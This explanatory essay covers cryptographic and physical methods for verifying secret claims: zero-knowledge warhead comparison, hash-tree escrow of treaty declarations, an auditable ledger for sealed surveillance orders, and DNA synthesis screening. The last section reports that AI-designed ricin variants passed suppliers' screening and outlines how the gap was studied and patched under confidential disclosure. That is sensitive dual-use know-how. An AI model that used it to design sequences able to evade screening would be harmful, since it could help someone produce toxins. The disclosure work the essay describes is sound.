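Glaser and colleagues explain their idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a secret number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags held the same number, but he can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

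*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes the version for warheads. A machine fires fast neutrons at the item, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. The counts would form an image of the inside, like an X-ray. That image would be highly secret, so the protocol prevents anyone from recording it.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds to the first. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe how the host uses this property. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector a preload of $N_{pre}$ bubbles, chosen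 so that

$$N_{pre} + N_{exp} = N_{max},$$

where $N_{exp}$ is the number of bubbles a genuine warhead should add at that position. Both sides agree on $N_{max}$ in advance. It is the count a detector would reach if nothing stood in the beam.

Suppose that $N_{max}$ is 1,000. Where a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to produce 400 bubbles, the host preloads the detector with 600. Behind a denser part, where only 250 are expected, the host preloads 750. Every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles. The inspector could have predicted that result before she arrived, so she learns nothing about the design from it.

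The random variation in the counts must not reveal the secret either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. If the host could preload exactly 600 bubbles every time, only the 400 from the warhead would vary, by about $\sqrt{400} = 20$. An inspector who saw many readings could measure this smaller spread and recover the secret 400. The preload must therefore have Poisson noise too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total then varies by about 32 no matter how much of the 1,000 comes from the warhead.

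A fake changes the bubble count. If it lets through enough neutrons to add 550 bubbles where a real warhead would add 400, the detector ends up at 1,150 instead of the agreed 1,000, a difference of almost five times the usual variation.

### Why the inspector chooses

A host who knows what the fake looks like can preload the detectors with 450 bubbles instead of 600, and the fake will pass. To prevent this, the host brings two sets of detectors to each test, and the inspector decides on the spot which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under inspection.

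The host's best chance is to prepare one set of detectors for the real warhead and one for the fake. If the inspector pairs them as he hoped, both items read 1,000. If she pairs them the other way, the fake reads 1,150 and the real warhead reads 850. He therefore has a one-half chance of escaping detection. Each round uses new detectors and a new choice by the inspector, so his chance of escaping detection in all $k$ rounds is $(1/2)^k$.

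This assumes that a wrong pairing always shows up. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for a test that misses a mismatch with probability $\beta$. They also consider $n$ items, including the reference, tested together. The host's chance of escaping one round is then at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\beta.$$

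| Rounds | Two items, perfect test | Two items, 10% of mismatches missed | Ten items, 10% of mismatches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 19% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0.02% |

The formula has $1/n$ because the host does best by faking either one item or every item except the reference. With one fake among ten items, the only set of detectors that matches it must be assigned to it by chance. With nine fakes, the only set made for a real warhead must be assigned to the reference. The chance is 1 in 10 in both cases. With five fakes, it would fall to 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to divide the sets between the real and fake items.

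A cheat could also preload both sets with 525, midway between the correct values for the real warhead and the fake. The detectors would then read 925 for the real warhead and 1,075 for the fake. Each reading differs from 1,000 by only about 2.4 times the usual variation, which could pass as chance at a single detector. But the deviation would recur in every round, and Philippe and colleagues expect repeated tests to expose it.

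Repeating a measurement with a neutron generator takes much longer than repeating a computation. A panel from two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, examined the proposal in September 2014. In their *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), they estimated that one measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that anyone could make many more than tens of measurements per warhead. According to the table, a handful would be enough against this kind of cheating, particularly if the inspectors tested items in batches.

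### Metal cubes under a black hood

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They prepared the detectors for this pattern, then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones. They exposed each pattern ten times and added up the bubbles, which gave an $N_{max}$ of 1,191.

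For each pattern they calculated how likely a genuine item would be to produce readings at least as uneven by chance:

| Pattern under the hood | Chance that a genuine item would look this uneven |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Swapped left to right | less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube added | less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

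The identical pattern gave a flat reading with about as much noise as the theory predicts, and the first three fakes stood out clearly. The last fake, the aluminium cube, was harder to detect. If the two sides had agreed to reject anything below 5%, they would have caught it but also rejected one genuine warhead in twenty. With a 1% limit, the cube would have passed. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. More bubbles would also help, because the random variation grows more slowly than the count.

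This is good evidence that the preloading works, but the experiment was very different from a warhead inspection. The team used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. They also knew what they were measuring, so the experiment tested the detectors, not whether an inspector could catch a host who was trying to cheat.

### A foil that scrambles the measurement

Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) object that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes in much the same way, so a host could choose a substitute material that produces the expected measurement. To address this, Glaser and others have proposed repeating the measurement with neutrons of several energies, because the isotopes respond differently at some of them.

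Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT (2016) proposed a different method, based on gamma rays, in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. The nuclei of each isotope absorb and re-emit gamma rays at a few precise energies. When a beam containing a wide range of energies passes through the warhead, uranium-235, for example, absorbs some of the rays at its own energies. The more uranium-235 there is in the beam's path, the fewer of those rays remain.

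This beam hits a foil that the host has made from the same isotopes in secret amounts. The remaining rays make the foil glow at the same energies, with a brightness that depends on both the warhead and the foil. The inspector measures only this glow, because thick lead shields her detectors from everything else. In a simplified example, a reading of 12 could mean that the warhead let through 30% of the rays and the foil turned them into a signal at a strength of 40, or that the warhead let through 60% and the foil's strength was 20. She can't tell which, but if the reference warhead and another item both give 12 with the same foil, they must have let through the same share of the rays.

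One such measurement adds up all the material along the beam, so a slab could give the same total as a shell. The inspectors therefore repeat it with the warhead turned in random directions. A fake would need to match the total in every direction, and Kemp told MIT News that building a new nuclear weapon would be easier than making such a fake. In the group's simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements detected a standard set of fakes with more than 99.9% probability.

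Vavrek and colleagues then tried the method in the laboratory with thin plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. In the fakes, lead replaced all of the uranium or, in one case, half of it. They report that the readings distinguished genuine objects from fakes with high confidence. As in the Princeton experiment, the objects were simple stand-ins, and the team did not test the weapon isotopes that matter most, such as uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

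The MIT method provides weaker secrecy because the inspector takes away real spectra, scrambled by the foil, whereas a flat reading contains nothing to decode. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't zero-knowledge and that it's uncertain how well it protects the design. The host can put extra plates of warhead material in the beam, so that even an inspector who worked out the total couldn't tell how much of it belonged to the weapon.

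### The reference warhead

Both methods show only that one object matches another. Marleau and colleagues considered this the main gap in the Princeton proposal. They wrote that even if every item a country had ever declared were identical, all of them could be equivalent to an empty container. The detectors would still fill up to exactly the agreed number, because $N_{max}$ is defined as the count an unobstructed beam produces.

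The usual answer is to take the reference warhead from a place where a fake would harm the host's own security. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors pick a warhead at random and both sides then guard it until it reaches the inspection site. The warhead's original location is evidence that it is genuine, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack has a strong reason to put real warheads on them. Marleau and colleagues replied that the host might have installed a fake on a missile to deceive inspectors.

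Choosing several warheads makes that plan much harder. Princeton University describes an alternative in which inspectors compare a large set of warheads, including some picked from deployed missiles. If all the warheads are identical and at least some are real, then all are real. Suppose half the missiles in a large field secretly carry fakes, and the inspector picks five at random. The chance that all five are fake is 1 in 32, the same as the chance that all five are real. In the other 30 cases, the comparison reveals a mixture. A host with fakes on nine missiles in ten would get an all-fake sample 59% of the time, but would have largely disarmed itself.

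So the argument depends on what the host would be willing to risk, which no detector measures. It also requires unbroken custody of the reference, which has to be present at every later inspection, perhaps for years. Vavrek and colleagues leave the question open because a full answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

### Leaks and trusted equipment

The inspector is guaranteed to learn nothing only if everything goes right. In an extreme example from Marleau and colleagues, the neutron source never switches on, so the inspector counts only the preloaded bubbles, which are a complete negative of the warhead. Smaller errors leak less. If the container is a few millimetres out of place, the edges of the parts inside show up as pairs of readings, one too high and one too low. Errors too slight to see in one test could add up over many. An ordinary false alarm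 is comparatively harmless because the deviation is only noise.

Some of these leaks have remedies. Philippe and colleagues have both sides monitor the neutron source with their own instruments. The host can also shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector sees that some readings were wrong but not where they came from. Marleau and colleagues thought shuffling might stop all of these leaks, but weren't sure that the spread of the shuffled counts was entirely safe.

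The same doubt affects any test of the equipment. An inspector would probably want to see the equipment reject a fake before trusting its acceptance of a warhead, but a rejected fake reveals part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues thought shuffling might solve this too. They also suggested letting the inspector bring her own object that should fail, though they said researchers would still have to work out how to share that result safely.

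The inspector also needs to trust the detectors. In the Princeton protocol, the host makes them and the inspector picks some at random to take home and test. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* reverses the roles. The inspector makes the detectors and fingerprints each one by recording how it scatters laser light from many points and angles. The host can X-ray the detectors and cut open a random few to check for hidden contents.

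Princeton University (2016) said its experiment left open questions about the reference warhead, the care of the preloaded detectors, and how to use a neutron beam safely on real weapons.

Even a flawless inspection convinces only the inspector. Someone who reads the results later can't know whether she chose at random or arranged her choices with the host. Marleau and colleagues note that cryptographers usually consider this an advantage, because the verifier can't pass his certainty on to others. In arms control it is a drawback, since other countries may want proof that the two sides aren't colluding. Anyone could run Google's verification software, but the public would have to take the inspector's word about the warhead, as it took the Board's word about the NSA's secret cases.

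### Sealing a whole inventory

Comparing warheads also can't reveal a warhead that the host country never presents. To detect one, the inspectors need a complete list of the host's warheads, which the host may refuse to provide because an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

In 2019 Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggested sealing a state's declaration at the start and opening it a piece at a time, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. Their main example is North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of its nuclear sites, while North Korea feared that the talks would collapse after it had handed over a list of targets. Despite the word "escrow", North Korea would keep the declaration itself rather than give it to a custodian, and would publish a single hash of it.

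A plain hash of the whole list would force North Korea to reveal everything at once or nothing. A hash tree avoids this. Take a country with four sites. For each site $i$, it writes an entry $m_i$, adds a random number $r_i$ and computes $h_i = H(m_i, r_i)$. It then hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the pair of results again:

$$a = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad b = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad R = H(a, b).$$

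It publishes only $R$, called the root. Suppose the entry for site 4 reads "storage bunker, 12 warheads". To open it a year later, the country reveals four things: $m_4$, $r_4$, $h_3$ and $a$. The inspectors compute $h_4$ from the first two, combine it with $h_3$ to get $b$, combine that with $a$ and check that the result is $R$. If the country had changed 12 to 10 in the meantime, $h_4$ would be different, and so would everything computed from it. The inspectors have also seen $h_3$ and $a$, but these reveal nothing about the other three sites.

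Doubling the number of entries in a tree adds one supporting hash to each opening, so an opening in a tree with 262,144 entries needs only 18.

Philippe and colleagues chose that size for North Korea. They divide a rectangle around the country into 151,200 points, spaced about a mile apart, and give each point its own place in the tree. An estimated 100 to 200 of the sealed entries would describe real sites, and the rest would record that nothing is there. Without the random numbers, every empty entry would have the same hash, and inspectors who opened one site could recognise an empty neighbour.

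An entry can also contain a second sealed entry, so a country could reveal that a place is a storage site while keeping the number of warheads sealed until just before an inspection. Each entry also includes a random number supplied by an outsider, which proves that the country sealed the entry after receiving that number. An independent timestamp would establish the latest date the country could have sealed it.

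If the country publishes only one root, the tree prevents it from sealing many contradictory files and later opening whichever one suits it, because the tree has a single entry for each place and the country can't change any of them. The tree doesn't force the country to open an entry, however. If the country leaves the talks, the other side has only 256 or 512 bits of meaningless data.

### What isn't on the list

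The order in which a country opens its entries affects how much the inspectors learn. Suppose it declares 150 sites and lies about 15. If the inspectors choose ten entries at random, they have a 66% chance of including at least one false one, and if they choose twenty, the chance is 90%. If the country chooses, it can leave all 15 until last. Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea may prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive, although random choices would give the United States more confidence.

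A secret site is harder to detect, because its entry records the location as empty. If a country has hidden five sites, inspectors who visited 1,000 supposedly empty points at random would have only about a 3% chance of finding one. They need a tip, such as a satellite picture of lorries arriving at a mine that is supposed to be closed. They can then ask the country to open the entry for those coordinates. If the entry lists the site, they wait for its turn, and if it doesn't, the country has to allow a special inspection.

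If the United States could name as many coordinates as it liked, it could extract the list of targets that the tree was designed to protect, so an agreement would have to limit the number of challenges. With only a few challenges, inspectors couldn't rely on guesses. Cryptography prevents the country from changing its story after a challenge, but inspectors would need ordinary intelligence work to decide which coordinates to challenge.

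Sealing records early could also help with the reference warhead. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) suggest that countries could seal records of the numbers, types and locations of their warheads now and reveal parts of them under a future treaty. A warhead with a sealed record going back twenty years would be harder to fake than one with a recent record, because the host would have had to plan the deception before knowing which warheads inspectors would choose.

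### Two proposals from 2025

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, extend the idea of sealed records to tactical weapons, which earlier treaties left out. They would give each warhead a cryptographic "passport", and a country would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that its records stay within the treaty's limits. This requires no intrusive inspections, so it avoids the special hardware and one-time measurements that they see as drawbacks of physical methods. But the proofs cover only the records, so they can't show that the object in the bunker is the one its passport describes, or that every warhead has a passport. Perry and Zhukov present the system as a complement to other ways of checking a treaty.

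The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025) considers a case where there may be no treaty. A country promises to limit its deployed long-range missiles and periodically shows that some of its silos are empty. It commits to its claims about the silos in a cryptographically protected declaration. A public source of random numbers determines which silos it must show, and satellites photograph them.

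This partly answers the complaint that an inspection convinces only the inspector. Anyone can confirm that the random numbers picked those silos, and anyone with access to satellite images can look at the silos. The method works because an empty silo has no design to protect. The public can't check a warhead this way or see missiles that the country keeps somewhere else.

### From a warhead to a seized device

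The agency that stopped the gas attack on the underground has a canister that, like a warhead, has a design it can't publish. Its chemists could build a copy and release the contents in a sealed chamber while a review panel watched. A physical comparison might then show that the seized canister matches the copy without revealing to the panel what is inside either one. Nobody has built such a test for gas canisters, and having a cleared chemist open one would be far cheaper. But if the comparison worked, it would solve the reference problem better than taking a warhead from a missile base does, because the panel would have seen the copy work, and nobody can set off a warhead to prove that it is real.

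The canister's origin is harder to establish. The agency has had it since the raid and could have made it. A warhead from a missile base is credible because the host didn't know which one the inspector would choose, and a raid offers no such choice. The closest substitute is probably to have a police laboratory take custody of the canister at the door of the flat.

No instrument can measure whether the men in the flat would have used it, so that part of the claim remains an estimate. A warhead inspector doesn't face this problem, because the treaty concerns what a country has, not what it intends to do with it.

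The list of sites also has no exact counterpart for plots. A country has a fixed number of square miles, so it can be made to seal an entry for every one, including the empty ones, but nobody can list every possible plot in this way. An agency could instead seal an entry for every day, and write "nothing" when nothing happened. A successful attack would expose a false "nothing", but a plot that collapsed by itself, or a raid on the wrong flat, might never come to light. Outsiders have no equivalent of satellite images to help them choose which days to ask about.

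## A public ledger for secret surveillance orders

If a security agency keeps the only record of its work, there is no other record to check it against. In ordinary police surveillance in the United States, by contrast, a judge signs an order for somebody's emails and a company hands them to investigators, so three parties with different interests know about the event. If each has to record it, comparing the records can reveal an omission by one of them.

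Frankle, Park and colleagues built a system around this idea, described in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), in response to complaints by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled surveillance requests. MIT News calls the system AUDIT. Courts often seal surveillance orders and forbid the company that receives one to tell its customer, because a suspect who found out could sabotage the investigation. The seals should be temporary, but courts forget about them and many become permanent in practice. A woman who wanted to know whether the police had read her emails would have to discover that a sealed order existed in one of the country's many courthouses, confirm that the seal had expired, and ask for the document.

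Secrecy also makes appeals rare. The target doesn't know about the order, the company saves money by cooperating, and an agency that loses may not appeal because a higher court's ruling could make future surveillance harder. No one knows how much of this surveillance there is, either. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, concerning 57,392 accounts, but the public knows this only because Google chose to publish it.

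Smith proposed that courts publish a cover sheet for every sealed order, listing the kind of data sought, the suspected crime, and the reasons for the seal and its length. Frankle and colleagues wanted to give the public more assurance than a cover sheet could, while revealing less to criminals.

### When the rule is secret too

Goldwasser and Park, two of the same researchers, had started with a harder problem in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017). When a government agency follows classified rules, outsiders know neither what it did nor what the law allowed it to do. The paper proposes sealing the agency's records and using zero-knowledge proofs to show that they obey the rules, without revealing the records or the rules. The scheme also prevents backdating and makes the agency account for any record it deletes.

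Such a proof can show that an agency obeyed a secret rule, but not that the rule was decent. If the rule allows the agency to read anyone's mail, every record will pass. The 2018 design mostly avoids this problem because the law on obtaining emails is public. It also adds the companies, which the earlier scheme left out, and totals that show the extent of surveillance.

### What each party posts

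The ledger is a public list where the parties can add entries but can't edit or delete them. Suppose investigators want the emails in a suspect's account.

When the judge approves the request, she posts a commitment to her order, along with at least the date the seal expires. Everyone can then see that a secret order exists and when to ask for it. This makes it harder to unseal orders selectively, because the public can tell when an embarrassing order is overdue, just as it can with any other order.

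The agency posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. In the prototype, the proof shows that two sealed entries contain the same email address without revealing it. The agency can produce this proof only if it knows the random number in the judge's commitment, so the judge includes that number in the secret order.

The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the agency's ledger entry matches the request it received. It then delivers the emails and posts a commitment to them, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.

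Even sealed entries can reveal information. In a district with few orders, any order posted by the local judge might alarm a gang. Judges could therefore sign as "a court in this circuit" without saying which one. An agency could also prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders, for example, without identifying the order. But outsiders then couldn't tell whether ten requests were based on ten different orders or on the same one.

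For secrets that may stay dangerous for decades, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that hide their contents perfectly, even from someone with unlimited computing power. The published value of such a commitment must fit every possible message equally well. An author with unlimited computing power could therefore open it to any of them, so the commitment is not perfectly binding. That tradeoff is probably right for a hazardous recipe, since a forged opening in fifty years would do less harm than a leak.

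### Adding numbers without sharing them

The courts also need to publish totals, such as how many orders they issued for Google's data. The design uses secure multiparty computation, a method that lets the courts calculate these totals from their private files without showing the files to one another.

Suppose three judges issued four, seven and two orders. Each judge splits her number into three shares. She picks two shares at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that all three add up to her number, counting only the last two digits. She keeps one share and sends one to each of the other judges.

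| | Share held by judge A | Share held by judge B | Share held by judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (4 orders) | 61 | 18 | 25 |
| Judge B (7 orders) | 35 | 90 | 82 |
| Judge C (2 orders) | 12 | 47 | 43 |
| Column total, last two digits | 08 | 55 | 50 |

Each judge adds up the shares she holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 113, and the last two digits are the correct total, 13. Judge A has seen that one of judge B's shares is 35, but she learns nothing about B's number from it, because the two shares she hasn't seen could bring that number to anything from 0 to 99.

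The total reveals some information about the individual counts. Judge A can subtract her own four orders and learn that the other two judges issued nine between them. If A and B share their numbers, they can work out C's. No protocol can prevent this, although it matters much less with hundreds of judges.

The method also doesn't check whether a judge entered the right number. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts are honest but forgetful. Outsiders could roughly check the number by counting the sealed orders on the ledger, but they couldn't see how many of those orders concerned Google.

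### A simulated judiciary

Frankle and colleagues modeled their calculation on the structure of the federal courts. Each of the roughly 900 federal judges splits her number into twelve shares, sends one to each of the twelve regional courts of appeals, and can then disconnect. The twelve courts do the rest. If all the judges exchanged shares with one another, the work would grow with the square of the number of judges, and the calculation would stop whenever one of them went offline. Each judge's number stays secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts' servers remains honest and uncompromised.

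Computing a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes when everyone took part equally, but less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges with the twelve appeal courts in the middle. Questions such as "how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google's data?" took much longer to answer. For these, the structure with appeal courts in the middle handled nearly 250 judges in about the time the old one needed for 35. Large runs took tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

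The zero-knowledge proofs were also practical. Each was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking that two entries matched took a few milliseconds, and checking that an entry matched one of 1,000 orders took about a third of a second.

These tests show that the computation is fast enough to be practical, but the test setup was far from a working court system. Every "judge" was a separate process on one computer, and the data were random numbers. The 20 seconds cover only the work of the twelve appeal courts after all the shares had arrived.

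The proofs also need a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, carry out the setup together, because it is safe as long as one participant is honest.

### How an omission shows up

In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to wiretap a love interest for about a year. A ledger would have made this much harder, because she would have had to prove that her request matched an order a judge had posted. No such order existed, so the phone company would have noticed that the proof was missing.

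Without a ledger, outsiders can only compare totals. *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* (Gidari, 2016) compares the 4,148 wiretaps that the courts reported for 2015 with the 11,633 that the four largest phone companies reported. The companies presumably counted the Brooklyn wiretap and the courts did not, but nobody could find one forged order in a gap of more than 7,000.

Most of that gap may have an innocent explanation. Just Security's *The Government’s Wiretap Orders Still Don’t Add Up* lists possible reasons, such as companies counting extensions separately or counting one order several times because it covered several phones. Extensions alone probably can't explain the gap. In 2025 courts reported 1,242 extensions and 1,735 wiretaps, so counting each extension as a new wiretap would have raised that year's total by about 72%, while the gap in 2015 was almost threefold. Gidari thought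 none of the explanations he had received made sense.

Matching individual records works better than comparing totals, and US courts already do it on a small scale. Federal law requires both judges and prosecutors to report wiretaps. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* identifies 249 federal and 80 state wiretaps that judges had reported and prosecutors had not. The year before, the figures were 402 and 156. Some prosecutors may have held back their reports to protect continuing investigations, but the office knows which reports are missing and marks them in its tables.

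This requires no cryptography. But it wouldn't have caught the Brooklyn forgery, because the judge didn't know about the wiretap and the prosecutor would hardly have reported it. Only the phone company had an independent record, and companies aren't part of the matching. Frankle and colleagues' design includes them, which gives more kinds of misconduct a possible witness:

| What goes wrong | Who could notice |
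|---|---|
| A court forgets to unseal an order | Anyone who reads the ledger |
| An agency forges an order | The company |
| An agency seals one request and sends another | The company |
| A company hands over more than the order allows | The agency |
| An agency and a company agree to post nothing | Nobody, unless the data turn up in court |

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology can't force anyone to record what really happened, so they rely on each party's wish not to look negligent or complicit. That incentive is weakest in the fourth row, because an agency that receives extra data has little reason to complain.

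### If everyone keeps quiet

The last row describes something that has happened. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that phone company employees had given the FBI customers' records after a spoken or emailed request, without any legal process, because they believed the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations. *SAMPL*, a 2019 proposal by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues that builds on the ledger, cites this finding.

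That is a serious weakness when checking claims about averted catastrophes. Independent record-keepers expose an omission only if their interests differ, and people who all believe they are helping to stop an attack may see their interests as the same. Panwar and colleagues add that a company that objects may stay silent for fear of retribution.

Frankle and colleagues propose that when prosecutors use the data as evidence, the judge should check that the ledger contains the right entries. This protects people who go on trial, but not those whom the police investigate and never charge. An agency that breaks up a plot in secret may never bring a case.

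Panwar and colleagues would send every request and every delivery through an independent body called the Enforcer, perhaps the inspector general's office. The emails would stay encrypted, with only the dates and times readable, so the Enforcer could check, without reading the emails, that the company sent no more than the order allowed. They also object that the earlier proofs show only that an agency knows what an order says, not that it complies. That is a little harsh, since matching email addresses does rule out spying on the wrong account, but the prototype didn't test, for example, whether the delivered emails fell within the dates on the order. The Enforcer would check this, but an employee willing to hand over records after a phone call could bypass the Enforcer as easily as the ledger.

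Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues point out in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* that earlier ledger schemes don't force anybody to leave a trace before getting the data. In their system, users' data are encrypted so that the company holds only part of what is needed to unlock them. A changing committee controls the rest and helps only after seeing proof of a valid warrant, and each request leaves an entry on the ledger. A sympathetic employee could bypass the ledger for the FBI only with help from a corrupt majority of the committee.

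A serious drawback of Fetzer and colleagues' system is that every user's encryption must include a backdoor for the state. Many security researchers oppose such backdoors because someone else may find a way to use them. Fetzer and colleagues also concede that the system isn't efficient enough for practical use.

### Surveillance without a judge

The ledger starts with a judge's order, so it can't count surveillance that never needed one. Senator Wyden's office (2026), in its summary of the *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026*, says there are hundreds of thousands of secret surveillance orders and subpoenas in criminal cases each year, and no official statistics for the methods agencies use most. The 1,735 wiretaps in the courts' report are a small and unusually well-documented part of this surveillance. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, nobody has to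 report a wiretap to it if one of the main parties to the conversation consented.

Companies could post an entry for every disclosure to the government, whether or not a judge had approved it. That would cover subpoenas, but not data that an agency collects with its own equipment, because there is no company to act as a second witness. The ledger also records nothing after the data is delivered. If an agent later searches a stored collection for somebody's name, neither the judge nor the company will know.

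Frankle and colleagues suggest using the system for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises national security surveillance and has complained that it can't independently assess whether agencies obey its orders. The ledger would give the court proofs about requests and deliveries, which would be better evidence than the agencies' word. But much of this material may stay secret permanently, so the expiry dates after which the public can demand to see an ordinary order would help little here.

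### Since 2018

No court or agency appears to have adopted the system, and no obvious successor from 2025 or 2026 brings the ledger closer to use in court. Cryptographic research on legal secrecy has continued on related problems. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research that combines computer science and law, includes a method for proving facts about the software used in an investigation without revealing the software.

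Legislators have preferred something closer to Judge Smith's cover sheet. Wyden's bill would require courts to publish basic information about every surveillance order and eventually unseal the orders. It would also require agencies to tell most targets about the surveillance once doing so would no longer endanger an investigation. Dreid (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Make Gov't Admit It Perused Your Emails*, reported the bill's reintroduction on 25 February 2026.

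The bill contains no commitments or zero-knowledge proofs, but notifying the target may do more for completeness than either. Only the target can be relied on not to sympathise with the investigators. If an agency notified her of one order and she later learned from the company that there had been three, she would have a strong reason to report the discrepancy. Someone the agency secretly watched without an order would still not find out unless the company told her.

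### Lawful orders that achieve nothing

If the system works perfectly, every request matches an order, every company delivers exactly what it should, and the total of, say, 1,000 orders is correct. The public then knows that the agencies followed the procedure and how often they used it. But the ledger would look the same whether all 1,000 orders were useless or each one stopped a bombing. It would not have settled whether the NSA's phone records made any difference to the 54 cases.

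Totals can mislead about the volume of surveillance as well. An order for one suspect's phone records and an order for every customer's records each add one to the count, so the courts would also need to publish the number of accounts affected.

The courts' wiretap report does include some results. By the end of 2025, that year's wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions. These figures show that wiretaps help produce criminal cases, but about half the wiretaps concerned drugs, and no one can tell from an arrest what the person would have done next.

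The sealed orders might also help because investigators have to tell a judge what they suspect, and why, to get one. If the judge seals that application with the order, then once the seal expires anyone can compare what the agency expected with what happened. For the gas attack on the underground, this could show that the agency had named the group to a judge, and described a plot against the railway, before the cleaner phoned the police. But neither the judge nor the company would have a record of whether the gas would have killed anyone.

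## DNA synthesis screening: findings held in custody and planted orders

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it from a company that makes DNA to order. A few sequences would help someone make a toxin or a virus, so many suppliers check orders before filling them. A supplier that refuses an order can rarely show that it prevented an attack, because the customer may have been an honest researcher who forgot the paperwork. But its overseers can test the screening by placing a suspicious order themselves and seeing whether it arrives.

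### What a screen looks for

DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. As *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes it, a supplier compares each order with curated databases of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern", and reviews any close match. It also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Screening is voluntary in most countries. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026).

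Part of the hazard list is public, because governments publish the names of the pathogens they control. The exact screening criteria are more sensitive, since anyone who knew them would also know what the screen ignores. Publishing the full list would also reveal any newly discovered danger added to it. A known gap is even more sensitive because, like an unpatched software flaw, it may exist at every supplier that uses the same tool, and the product that gets through could be a weapon.

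### Ten months of quiet repair

In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and David Baker, a protein scientist at the University of Washington, prepared a case study for a workshop on AI safety. They used AI to design variants of the toxin ricin and submitted them to four DNA suppliers. Nearly all the variants passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

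The team kept the finding confidential and worked with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on a fix, much as software researchers withhold a flaw until a patch is ready. *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025) reports that this took ten months. The team started from a database of dangerous natural proteins and used AI software to generate many variants of each. A computer model estimated how likely each variant was to work like the original. The team then ran the variants through the suppliers' screening tools, compared the results with the estimates, and repeated the process.

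*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop. According to Microsoft's summary of the paper, thousands of variants had gone undetected before the repair. Horvitz writes that suppliers have adopted the patches globally and that screening is now "significantly more AI-resilient".

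Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the four patched tools in a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They gave the tools a harder version of the task, using 5,505 sequences that were mostly AI-designed variants and 1,036 harmless ones. Two did well without further changes. A third missed many of the dangerous variants and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

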